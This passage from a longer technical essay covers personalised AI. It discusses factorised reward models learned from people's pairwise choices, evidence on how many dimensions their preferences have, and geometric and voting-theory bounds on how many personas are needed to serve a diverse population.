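4. **Question new users.** The base functions stay fixed, and 10 to 20 comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. Each comparison is the one whose outcome is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

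We can choose the base functions in more than one way, as with the axes of Schwartz's circle. Brevity and warmth would give the same predictions as their sum and their difference, so the data can suggest how many functions are useful but not which ones are real.

### Where the number six comes from

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of base functions and found diminishing returns beyond six. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. But PRISM's participants didn't judge the same pairs of answers, so their entries in the table in step 1 wouldn't have overlapped.

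To fill it, the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, including their age, religion and stated values, and asked it which answer that person would prefer. They collected about 110,000 simulated choices, with 50 simulated users for each pair of answers. Only the profiles came from real people, so the number six may partly reflect how GPT-4o simulates differences between people. Park and colleagues found that simulated people's survey answers vary along fewer dimensions than real people's, which suggests that six could be too low.

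The number also depends on how many comparisons the researchers had for each user. They allowed 40, and each extra function adds a weight to estimate from them. With more comparisons, a seventh or eighth function might have been worthwhile. A scree test found a bend in the table's eigenvalues at about the same point, but it used the same simulated choices, so it isn't independent evidence.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the system used to learn their weights. They then made 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

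This result shows that functions learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones, but it gives little evidence of how many functions people need. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The test also didn't include a revision designed to please the whole group. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, a single model that gave shorter answers might have won nearly as often.

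### Results from real people's choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, uses the same weighted sum as PReF, but the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. This places each user in the convex hull of the base functions, while PReF allows the whole linear span.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real choices from PRISM and from 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. They considered between two and 50 base functions and kept the number that best predicted held-out choices, but didn't report that number.

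Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with a new method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Most methods estimate a single set of weights for each user, even if the user has made only three choices. VRF estimates a range of plausible preferences, which is wider for users who have made few choices or contradictory ones. In training, it gives less influence to choices on which the base functions disagree.

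The table shows the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Test | People | One shared reward | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, in the LoRe study | 1,286 | 62.5% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, in the VRF study | 1,246 | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Summaries, in the LoRe study | 40 | 63.7% | 66.5% | – |
| Summaries, in the VRF study | 40 | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The two studies got very different results on PRISM. LoRe beat the shared reward by 8.5 percentage points in Bose and colleagues' study but did no better than it in Lee and colleagues' study. Too little data can't be the reason, because Lee and colleagues had about nine comparisons per person to learn from, while Bose and colleagues had about four. The studies also started from different language models. Bose and colleagues added a simple layer to an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained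 a small general-purpose model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because VRF gained less than a percentage point when Lee and colleagues replaced the small model with one 13 times larger.

VRF's gains of about two points are a more cautious estimate of what factorisation adds for real people. These gains are small, but the highest achievable accuracy is unknown because neither study measured how often people would make the same choice twice.

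Lee and colleagues also tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 base functions. Twelve worked best on PRISM and eight on the summaries, and performance declined slightly with more. The PRISM result is the best available count of dimensions from real choices between AI answers. It is approximate, because the researchers didn't try the numbers in between and the differences were small. The result on the summaries is weaker evidence, because the base functions came from only 20 of the 40 people.

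### Why components can outnumber dimensions

The best number of functions can be larger than the number of dimensions along which people differ. Barreto and colleagues showed this with simulated raters whose tastes they knew exactly. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each feature, so there were 2¹³, or 8,192, possible raters.

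They then trained a factorised model that had to learn its own features. As raters disagreed more, a single shared reward became less accurate. The factorised model's accuracy stayed almost constant, but only if it learned at least 32 features, when the true number was 13. The extra features presumably helped the network approximate the real ones. Similarly, PRISM's 12 functions don't establish that its participants differ along 12 dimensions.

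The highest count comes from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took an existing dataset of 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and used a language model to represent each answer as a long list of numbers. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's. PCA on these differences produced thousands of components, each of which can serve as a base function. They used the first 100, and adding more brought little benefit.

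The data didn't record who made each choice, so this count doesn't measure how people differ. For example, if many pairs contain one correct answer and one wrong one, correctness will be a large component even if nobody prefers wrong answers.

The tests also used categories from existing benchmarks, such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, as "users" in place of people. With five comparisons from each category, the 100 components raised accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0% on one benchmark. But 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so nearly three-quarters of the gain came from having many functions to reweight. With a larger language model, the better of two random sets achieved only about a third of the gain, so PCA's directions do seem to help.

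Barreto and colleagues found another reason to record who makes each choice. When they trained a shared reward model without distinguishing between raters, adjusting its last layer for each new rater made it no more accurate. In their simulations, features that described the average rater didn't capture how raters differed.

### The sample has to contain the disagreement

A base function can be learned only from people whose choices depend on it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) states this precisely as the *user-diversity condition*, which requires the users' weights to span every direction in the space of base functions that could change which answer is best for someone.

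Suppose a system learns from the choices of users who all care equally about brevity and warmth. It can infer the total of an answer's two scores, but not how much each contributes. It therefore can't determine which of two answers with the same total to recommend to a user who cares slightly more about brevity. Adding Olga's and Pedro's choices would solve the problem, because they weigh the two qualities differently.

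Kang measures the consequences with *regret*, the difference in reward between a user's best answer and the one the system recommends. If the condition holds and each user has a clear favourite among the possible answers, the total regret of a simple learning method stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the condition fails, then for every method in a broad class there are cases where total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. In a simulation with ten varied users and ten base functions, nearly all the mistakes came early.

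The theorem shows why a narrow sample can make preferences look simpler than they are. If 28 young scientists all think alike about religious tradition, their choices can't reveal a dimension for it. Nor can anyone's choices reveal one if the answers all treat religion the same way. The theorem can't show that a fixed number of base functions describes everyone, because it assumes this.

More people are therefore often worth more than more comparisons per person. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error in the whole population. With many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to:

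**√((variation within people / comparisons per person + variation between people) / number of people)**

Suppose that prediction errors have a variance of 0.9 within people and 0.1 between them, and that a developer can collect 4,000 comparisons. The formula gives 0.052 if 40 people make 100 comparisons each, and 0.016 if 4,000 people make one each. But one comparison per person would be useless for counting dimensions, because it can't show which preferences go together. A better compromise would be a large sample of people who each make a few dozen comparisons.

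### When a shared reward does better

Personalised reward models sometimes do worse than a shared one. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to 30 versions of a text for each user, such as a product review or the title of a paper. A reward model then picked one version, and Zhang and He measured how closely the wording of that version matched what the user had written.

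For product reviews, reward models trained separately for each user made worse picks than one trained on all users, even though their scores correlated slightly better on average with the true match (0.43 versus 0.40). For 25% of users, the personal model gave nearly the same score to every version, so it was almost no help in choosing. On paper titles, the shared model did no better than a random pick, and for 46% of the prompts it tended to prefer the worse versions.

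Zhang and He improved the personal models by training them to estimate their own uncertainty, which reduced the influence of inconsistent examples. With 30 versions to choose from, the new models closed 51% to 84% of the gap to a perfect pick, depending on the task. The original models therefore failed more because their estimates were unreliable than because users didn't really differ. But the study covered only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, and most people would provide less data.

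These were separate models for each user. Factorisation should be more reliable because users share the base functions, but it can fail too. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on simulated users with very diverse preferences. The shared reward was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 89.0% for LoRe and 87.7% for PReF. PReF reached 94.4% for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones. VRF was the most accurate, at 95.3%. Kang also cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which shared models often matched or beat personalised ones, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the resulting answers.

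A shared reward can outperform personalised ones even when people disagree, because with only a few comparisons per person, errors in estimating someone's weights can outweigh the benefit of personalising. Matching users to personas from a short quiz could fail for the same reason, but that isn't evidence that one persona would suit everyone.

### Style and values

Many of the functions in these studies concern how an answer is written. PReF's volunteers received answers that varied in length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Lee and colleagues had a language model label VRF's functions on PRISM, and the labels included "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". Another was "empathetic & principled", which is closer to a value.

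People's preferences among AI answers can be about style or values. If someone asks whether to give up a job abroad to care for a sick parent, two people could both want a short, warm reply but disagree completely about the advice, because one puts more weight on duty and the other on ambition. Some dimensions are harder to classify. A preference for confident answers, for example, could be about tone or about how honest a model should be when it is unsure.

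Dimensions of style are probably easier to detect in these counts than dimensions of value, because every answer has a length and a tone, but most prompts don't raise a moral question. A dimension of value might therefore affect so few choices in a dataset that it looks like noise. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem on PRISM by keeping only controversial prompts, so some of their six functions may concern values. But they labelled only the functions from their other dataset, which they had built from the seven style traits.

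A more direct test would use pairs of answers that match in length and tone but recommend different actions. Researchers could then count how many functions improve predictions of people's choices on new topics. Mitic and colleagues' dilemmas come close to this but cover only five values.

The distinction between style and values affects how many personas a developer needs. Any persona can write briefly or at length, so style can be a setting within each persona, and only differences in values require separate ones. A few comparisons may also work better than written instructions for choosing that setting. PRISM's participants had described how they wanted a model to behave, and answers that followed their descriptions beat the default answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat the default 80.2% of the time after ten comparisons, though a language model again stood in for the participants.

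## How many personas does the geometry require?

Even if researchers agreed on how many dimensions people's values have, the number of personas needed would still depend on what "enough" means. It could mean that everyone's values lie in the personas' linear span, in their convex hull, or within a stated distance of at least one persona. In six dimensions, six personas are enough to meet the first criterion, but strict versions of the other two can require hundreds.

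To compare the three, suppose that people's value profiles are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. The average person is at the centre, the most unusual people are at distance 1 from it, and the distance between two profiles measures how much they disagree. In one dimension the ball is a line from −1 to 1, and in two it is a disc. Real populations are less regular, but the ball shows how the number of dimensions alone affects how many personas are needed.

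### One persona per dimension for the span

If we measure every profile from the average, *d* personas can span the space as long as they are *independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Fewer than *d* can't span it, because each persona adds at most one new direction. If the weights also have to sum to one, as they did for Ines and Farid in the first section, we need *d* + 1 personas.

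Even when so few personas span the space, the weights needed to mix them can be impractical. Suppose there are two dimensions and the personas are at (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A person at (0, 1) is in their span, but the weights are −10 and 10. An error of 0.05 in one persona's profile would then shift the mix by 0.5, which is half the distance from the average person to the most unusual one.

### A small hull needs extreme personas

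In *d* dimensions, a hull needs at least *d* + 1 personas to have any interior. Two personas form only a line segment, three can form a triangle, and four can form a solid pyramid. The most even arrangement of *d* + 1 personas is a *regular simplex*, in which all the personas are the same distance apart.

To enclose the whole ball, the simplex has to be large:

1. Put the personas at distance R from the centre. Their profiles add up to zero, because the centre is their average.
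2. The profiles of all but one persona therefore add up to the exact opposite of the remaining one. There are *d* of them, so their average is at distance R/d from the centre.
3. That average is the middle of a flat face, and it is the point of the face closest to the centre. The ball fits inside only if R/d is at least 1, so R has to be at least *d*.

In six dimensions, each of the seven personas has to be six times as far from the average as the most unusual person. Suppose the average person gives 5% of their income to charity and the most generous gives 15%. A persona six times as far out in that direction would give 65%. A persona equally far out in the opposite direction would have to give −55%, which is impossible.

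With 2*d* personas, each can be less extreme. Each dimension gets a pair, one at each end. If every persona is at distance R, their hull contains everyone whose positions, ignoring minus signs, add up to no more than R. The hardest people to enclose are those at the edge of the ball who are equally far from average on every dimension. Their *d* positions are each 1/√d and add up to √d, so R has to be √d. In six dimensions, 12 personas at a distance of about 2.4 are enough. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball 1997) gives both ratios, *d* for the simplex and √d for the pairs.

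Personas like these are useful only when blended. A blend of all 12 could serve someone near the centre well, but each persona alone would be further from that person than anyone in the population is.

### How many personas make extremes unnecessary?

The more moderate the personas are, the more of them are needed to enclose the ball, because each one covers a narrower range of directions. Together, the personas have to reach at least distance 1 in every direction. Otherwise, a plane could separate someone at the edge of the ball from all of them. A persona at distance 2 reaches that far only in directions within 60° of its own, and one at distance 1.1 only within about 25°.

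In two dimensions, a persona at distance 2 covers the third of all directions that lie within 60° of its own, so three personas are enough. In ten dimensions, the same angle covers only 5.9% of directions, so at least 18 personas are necessary. If personas can be at most 10% more extreme than the most unusual person, each covers about 14% of directions in two dimensions but only 0.005% in ten. Eight personas are then enough in two dimensions, but ten dimensions require over 18,000.

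Ball uses this argument to find how many flat faces a nearly round solid must have. Applied to personas no further out than R, it gives a simple lower limit:

**number of personas ≥ e^(d / 2R²)**

Here e is about 2.718. The formula is weak when there are only a few dimensions, where measuring the angles directly gives much higher numbers. In 100 dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of 268,000 personas if they can be up to twice as extreme as the most extreme person.

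A lopsided population can be even harder to enclose. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (2026) compares populations that are symmetric about their average with ones that aren't. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, N personas need to be about √(d / log N) times as extreme as the population if it is symmetric, but they may need to be d / log N times as extreme if it isn't. With 1,000 personas in 100 dimensions, these multiples are about 4 and 14.

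### Personas from inside the population

If a developer requires every persona to hold values that some real person could hold, no finite number of personas can enclose everyone in two or more dimensions, because the ball of human values is round and the personas' hull has flat faces. The remaining question is what share of people they can enclose.

*Approximation of the Sphere by Polytopes having Few Vertices* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) reproduces a short proof by György Elekes that *n* personas enclose less than *n* / 2^*d* of the *d*-dimensional ball. Each persona gets a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre to that persona. If a person is in the hull, at least one persona must be at least as far out in that person's direction as the person is. The lines from the person to the centre and to that persona then meet at 90° or more, which puts the person inside the persona's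 small ball. Each small ball has at most half the radius of the full ball, so it holds at most 1/2^*d* of the population. In ten dimensions that is about 0.1%, so 100 personas would enclose less than 10% of people.

The real requirement is much higher, because most of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In ten dimensions, half the people are more than 0.93 of the radius from the centre. A persona from inside the population can help enclose someone at that distance only if it is within 21° of their direction. Bárány and Füredi sharpen Elekes's limit by treating the outer part of the ball separately. By their version, we need over 110 personas to enclose half the population in six dimensions and over 27,000 in ten.

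Enclosing nearly everyone takes more than roughly d^(d/2) personas, a number that grows faster than any exponential. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) describes how the share of people enclosed rises with the number of personas when the personas are a random sample of the population. In high dimensions, it takes about (d / 2x)^(d/2) personas to enclose a share of e^(−x). Going from 37% of people (x = 1) to 90% (x = 0.105) therefore multiplies the number of personas by roughly 3.1^d.

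The number of personas needed depends as much on the shape of the population as on the number of dimensions. Suppose people fill a cube instead of a ball, so that any combination of positions between −1 and 1 is equally common, and personas are picked at random from the cube's corners, where every position is either −1 or 1. Bonnet and colleagues cite a result by Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid that about 1.21^d of these personas enclose nearly the whole cube when the number of dimensions, d, is large. In 100 dimensions, that is about 240 million personas, compared with about 10^100 for the ball.

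The difference comes from the cube's corners, which are √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face. A cube-shaped population therefore contains very extreme people who can serve as models for personas. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) shows that exponentially many random points are also enough for a simplex, which has even sharper corners.

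### Why a new person usually falls outside

The share of the ball that a sample encloses is also the chance that a new person falls inside the sample's hull. By Elekes's limit, this chance is below n / 2^d for any sample of *n* people. In a random sample of 100 people in 20 dimensions, the chance that anyone is a weighted average of the other 99 is less than 1%. *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) studies this question in detail. A random sample of far fewer than 2^(d/2) people probably contains nobody who is a weighted average of the others.

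*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tested the same idea on images. The researchers used a neural network to turn each image into 512 numbers and kept a random selection of these. They then checked how many of 100,000 new images were in the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

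The paper cites Bárány and Füredi for the claim that a new point probably falls inside the convex hull of a sample once the sample exceeds about 2^(d/2) / d points. But their result concerns whether any point in the sample falls inside the hull of the others, which is much more likely in a large sample than a particular new point falling inside. By Elekes's bound, the hull of 2^(d/2) points fills at most 1/2^(d/2) of the ball, or about 3% in ten dimensions. The paper's experiments don't depend on this mistake, and the correct theory strengthens their conclusion.

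Balestriero and colleagues also found that the relevant *d* is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data. When they placed points along a single curve that wound through many dimensions, new points fell outside the hull as though the data had all of those dimensions. In the earlier tax example, people's answers depended on one underlying position but formed an arch that took up two dimensions, so a hull has to enclose both.

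### The centre is much easier to enclose

The average person is the easiest to enclose. A formula that James Wendel worked out in the 1960s gives the chance that N random personas enclose that person, assuming each persona is as likely to have a given profile as the opposite one.

In two dimensions, the personas miss the centre only if they all lie on one side of some line through it. Suppose each of N personas has its own line through the centre and is equally likely to be on either half of that line. There are then 2^N possible combinations. A half-plane turned through a full circle about the centre contains 2N of these combinations in turn, and those are the ones that miss the centre. With four personas, the chance of a miss is 8/16, or one half.

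Counting the combinations in *d* dimensions leads to a rule that *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) puts in terms of coin tosses:

**chance of missing the centre = chance that N − 1 fair tosses give at most d − 1 heads**

With N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses. Getting at most *d* − 1 heads is as likely as getting at least *d*, so the chance is one half. In six dimensions, 12 random personas have an even chance of enclosing the average person, and 18 have a 93% chance. But 12 personas from inside the population enclose less than 12/64, or 19%, of people. Enclosing the average person is therefore poor evidence that a hull encloses many others.

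*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) extends the result to people away from the centre. It measures how unusual someone is by their *depth*, the smallest share of the population that a flat plane through that person can leave on one side. In a symmetric population, the average person's depth is 1/2. The number of random personas needed for an even chance of enclosing someone is between 1/(2 × depth) and (3d + 1)/depth, where d is the number of dimensions. For someone with a depth of 1% in six dimensions, that is between 50 and 1,900 personas.

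Hayakawa and colleagues also cite a proof by Wagner and Welzl that no continuous distribution gives a better chance of enclosing a point than Wendel's formula does, so a lopsided set of personas still needs at least 2*d* for an even chance. It may not need many more, though. *Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022) shows that for a wide class of single-peaked populations, including bell-shaped ones, about 8.2 × *d* random personas are always enough for an even chance of enclosing the average person. That is at most 49 in six dimensions.

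### Covers need exponentially many personas

A cover doesn't rely on blending, so it has to put a persona near every person. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, gives limits on how many this takes for any distance *e* up to 1:

**(1/e)^d ≤ number of personas ≤ (1 + 2/e)^d**

The lower limit comes from comparing volumes. A persona covers a ball of radius *e*, which holds at most a fraction e^d of the population, so it takes at least (1/e)^d personas to cover everyone.

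We can derive the upper limit by adding personas one at a time, always choosing a person who is more than *e* from every existing persona, until no such person is left. Everyone is then within *e* of a persona. Any two personas are more than *e* apart, so balls of radius e/2 around them don't overlap, and these balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + e/2. The number of personas is therefore at most the volume of the large ball divided by the volume of a small one, which is (1 + 2/e)^d.

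At a distance of 0.5, the lower and upper limits are 4 and 25 personas in two dimensions, and 64 and 15,625 in six. The true number in two dimensions is 7, with one persona in the middle and six around it. A distance of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard, because for the most unusual people, the persona can miss up to a quarter of their difference from the average, measured in squared distance. Halving the distance to 0.25 raises the lower limit in six dimensions from 64 to 4,096.

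### The counts side by side

| Requirement | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the span | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Everyone in the hull, fewest personas | 2 at distance 1 | 3 at distance 2 | 7 at distance 6 | 11 at distance 10 |
| Everyone in the hull, opposite pairs | 2 at distance 1 | 4 at distance 1.4 | 12 at distance 2.4 | 20 at distance 3.2 |
| Everyone in the hull, personas at most 10% more extreme than anyone | 2 | 8 | over 430 | over 18,000 |
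| Half of people in the hull, no persona outside the population | 2 | 4 | over 110 | over 27,000 |
| Even chance that random personas enclose the average person | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Everyone within 0.5 of a persona | 2 (limits: 2 to 5) | 7 (limits: 4 to 25) | 64 to 15,625 | 1,024 to 9,765,625 |

If values have only one or two dimensions, eight personas are enough to meet every requirement. If they have six, a short list can work only if the personas are far more extreme than their users and users can blend them. Counts from political surveys are mostly at the low end of this range, while those for moral values and for preferences among AI answers are often six or more.

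### When a few dimensions dominate

The ball is equally wide in every dimension, but people usually differ much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose there are six dimensions, and people reach a distance of 1 from the average on two of them but only 0.2 on the other four combined. A persona that is average on the four minor dimensions is then at most 0.2 from anyone on those four. To be within 0.5 of someone overall, it has to be within √(0.5² − 0.2²), or about 0.46, of them on the two main dimensions. Eight personas are enough, with one in the middle and seven around it, while a ball with six equal dimensions would need at least 64.

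If people can accept an error of 0.2, a hull also needs only three personas, at distance 2 on the two main dimensions, instead of seven at distance 6. The number of personas needed therefore depends on how many dimensions are wide compared with the error people can accept. A seventh or eighth dimension can be statistically real but too narrow to require another persona.

Tight clusters reduce the number of personas needed to cover a population even further. If people in ten dimensions form five groups, each within 0.5 of its own centre, five personas placed at those centres cover everyone. The reduction is smaller when clusters overlap, as the archetypes in the World Values Survey do, because people between two centres still need a nearby persona or a blend of personas.

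Even when most people are near average on each dimension, few are near average on all of them, which limits how much this clustering helps. If six unrelated dimensions each have a bell-shaped distribution, 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the average on any one of them, but only 10% are on all six. With ten dimensions, it is 2%. Balestriero and colleagues found that the sample size needed to enclose a new person also grows exponentially with *d* for bell-shaped data.

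### How many personas does one person's mix need?

Even if a developer has to offer hundreds of personas, each user might need only a few. *Carathéodory's theorem* guarantees that anyone in the hull is a weighted average of at most *d* + 1 personas. If a mix uses more than that, we can shift weight among its personas without changing the result until one weight reaches zero, and then drop that persona. On a two-dimensional map, three personas are always enough, as they were for Grace in the first section.

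An approximate mix can use fewer. Vershynin presents a version of the theorem in which all the personas are inside the ball. For anyone in the hull, some equal mix of *k* personas, possibly with repeats, comes within **1/√k** of their profile. The proof treats the person's exact weights as probabilities:

1. Draw *k* personas at random, picking each with a probability equal to its weight in the exact mix. On average, a draw matches the person's profile.
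2. The expected squared distance between a single draw and the person is at most 1, because every persona is within 1 of the centre.
3. Averaging *k* independent draws divides the expected squared distance by *k*, so it is at most 1/k. At least one possible set of draws must do as well as the average, which puts it within 1/√k.

This result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. In 50 dimensions, matching a person exactly could take 51 personas, but 16 are enough to come within 0.25. The saving is small in six dimensions, where seven personas are enough for an exact match. Four are enough to come within 0.5, but the result guarantees 0.25 only with 16.

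When the personas are extreme, accepting some error may no longer reduce the number of ingredients needed. *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015) gives an error limit of R/√k for a mix of k ingredients drawn from personas at distance R from the center. The number of ingredients needed to guarantee a given error this way grows with the square of R. For an error of 0.5, this bound requires 24 ingredients with the 12 paired personas in six dimensions and 144 with the seven personas of the simplex. The exact theorem needs at most seven in either case.

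The approximate theorem could still help a developer who wants to offer ready-made blends of moderate personas. Seven personas combined four at a time, with repeats allowed, make 210 blends, and everyone in the hull is within 0.5 of at least one blend. But if the seven come from inside a six-dimensional population, their hull contains less than 11% of people.

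## How many personas are enough if each person must pick one?

The number of personas needed to put one close to every person grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Voting theorists have studied a weaker standard, which a list meets if there is no other persona that most people would prefer to every persona on the list. Five personas can meet this standard for any population, however many dimensions its values have.

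### Lists that no single outsider can beat

Suppose everyone ranks all the personas a developer could build, and each person then uses their favourite from a short list. The list is a *Condorcet winning set* if no outside persona has a majority who prefer it to every persona on the list. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician who showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

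*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six voters and six candidates. The candidates could equally be personas A to F. The first person ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F. The second ranks them B, C, D, E, F, A, and each further person moves one more letter from the front to the back. Whichever single persona the developer offers, five of the six people would prefer the same alternative. For example, five prefer A to B, and five prefer F to A. But C and F together form a winning set, because at most two people prefer any one of the other personas to both C and F.

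Two personas are not always enough. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine, who introduced winning sets in 2011, showed this by putting one circle of rankings inside another. We can do the same with 15 people and 15 personas, splitting the personas into red, green and blue families of five. Five people rank the families red, green, blue; five rank them green, blue, red; and five rank them blue, red, green. Within each group of five people, the rankings of each family's members form a circle like the one above.

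- If both personas on the list are red, ten of the 15 people prefer any blue persona to both.
- If one is red and one is green, ten people rank the red family above the green one. Eight of them also prefer a particular other red persona to the red one on the list, so that persona has a majority of eight to seven. The same happens with any two families.
- If the list has one persona from each family, no outsider gets more than four votes. A red outsider, for example, can win over only people who rank the red family first.

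### Why five are enough

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine also found an upper limit on how many options the list needs, and it grows slowly with the number of options available. Some option always beats at least half of the others in head-to-head votes. One can build the list by adding that option, discarding the ones it beats, and repeating with the rest until none are left. With 1,000 possible personas, the list needs at most ten.

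Work published in 2020 implied that 32 options are enough, however many there are to choose from, and Charikar and colleagues reduced this to six. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five, using market theory in the proof. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof without market theory.

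The proof uses a lottery that gives each persona some probability of being drawn. Each person has a column of height 1, in which the personas are stacked from least liked to most liked. Each persona's block is as tall as its probability. A line crosses every column at height *t*, which is 0.669 for a list of five personas.

1. **No persona is above the line too often.** If we draw a persona from the lottery, the chance that its whole block is above a given person's line is at most 1 − t, or 33.1%. Some personas could still be above the line for many more people than others. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for some lottery this doesn't happen, and each persona is above the line for at most 33.1% of people.
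2. **Some list reaches most people.** Draw five personas from this lottery. For any one person, the chance that a draw stays entirely below the line is at most *t*, so the chance that all five do is at most t⁵, or 13.4%. At least one possible list must do as well as the average, so some list misses at most 13.4% of people.
3. **Add the two groups.** Suppose someone prefers an outsider to all five personas on that list. Either the list missed this person, or one of the five reaches their line and the outsider is entirely above it. The first group is at most 13.4% of people and the second at most 33.1%, which makes 46.5% in total.

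For a list of *k* personas, the same steps give a limit of 1 − t + t^k. The best height for the line is t = k^(−1/(k−1)), and the limit becomes:

**largest share who prefer one outsider = 1 − (k − 1) / k^(k/(k−1))**

The table compares this limit with the best known examples of populations that are hard to satisfy. In those examples, every list of *k* options leaves out an option that almost 2/(k + 1) of people prefer to everything on the list.

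| Personas on the list | Some list keeps every outsider's share to at most | Hardest known populations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 62% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 40% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 18% |

Five is the smallest number for which the limit is below half. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjecture that three are always enough, but Colinot and Newman (2026) note in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* that the question is still open. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) showed by computer in *MILP the Gap* that three are enough when there are fewer than nine options. The research organisation Epoch AI includes finding an election that needs four in its collection of unsolved problems, under the title *Condorcet Winning Sets*.

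Knowing the number of dimensions helps a little. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) proves that four personas are enough if people and personas can be placed on a two-dimensional map and everyone prefers closer personas. On a line, one is enough, because the median person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

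The proof shows that a good list exists without giving a practical way to find it. Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, notes that this is true of all the known proofs. The lack of a practical method matters less for a developer with a modest number of candidates. With 50 possible personas there are about 2.1 million lists of five, and a computer can check them all, though getting people to rank 50 personas reliably would be harder.

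### What a majority can overlook

The standard is so weak that, on a single dimension, a persona at the median meets it even if the population consists of two hostile camps and a few people in between.

A large minority can also be left out completely. Suppose 45% of people share the same values and the other 55% are spread among five nearby positions. A list with one persona at each of those five positions is a winning set and meets the stricter limit of 46.5%, though no persona is close to the 45%.

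The standard also tests the list against only one missing persona at a time. If three missing personas are each the favourite of a different third of the population, everyone would rather have a persona that isn't on the list. The list still passes, because no single missing persona gets more than a third of the votes.

A stricter threshold protects smaller groups. By the formula above, 47 personas are enough to guarantee that no more than 10% of people prefer any one missing persona to every persona on the list. Some populations need at least 19. For long lists, the number needed is at most about 4.91 divided by the threshold. These numbers still don't depend on the number of dimensions, but they are more than a few. The guarantee also protects only groups whose members agree on which persona is missing.

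Rankings don't measure how well a persona suits anyone, since a person's favourite from a bad list is still a bad match. Peters proves a limited guarantee for the average person. Suppose people prefer personas closer to them, and let *s* be the largest share of people who prefer any single persona outside the list to every persona on it. Then the total distance from people to their nearest listed persona is at most (1 + s)/(1 − s) times what it would be if everyone used the best single persona. This factor is 2.74 for the best list of five and 1.87 for the best list of ten. Because both factors are above 1, the list could serve people worse than one well-chosen persona. The guarantee is weak partly because it assumes that the developer knows only people's rankings. With only that information, no fixed rule for choosing a single persona can guarantee a factor below 3.

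Song and colleagues instead criticise the standard for comparing an outsider only with each voter's favourite member of the list, which they consider hard to justify for, say, a committee of 20. That comparison is right for people who each use one persona, but it would be too weak for people who want a second opinion. A standard for them could require that at least half of the population prefer two or more personas on the list to any given outsider. Song and colleagues' results imply that 19 personas are enough to meet this requirement and that some populations need at least five.

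### Matching how people split

Another approach is to make the personas disagree as often as people do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small group of reward functions with weights that sum to one. The group is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. A developer can then train one persona on each function.

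Suppose three functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two rank answer A above answer B. Their weights add up to 0.8, so the group predicts that 80% of people prefer A. If the true figure is 76%, the squared error is 0.04², or 0.0016. The group's calibration error is the average of these squared errors over all pairs of answers.

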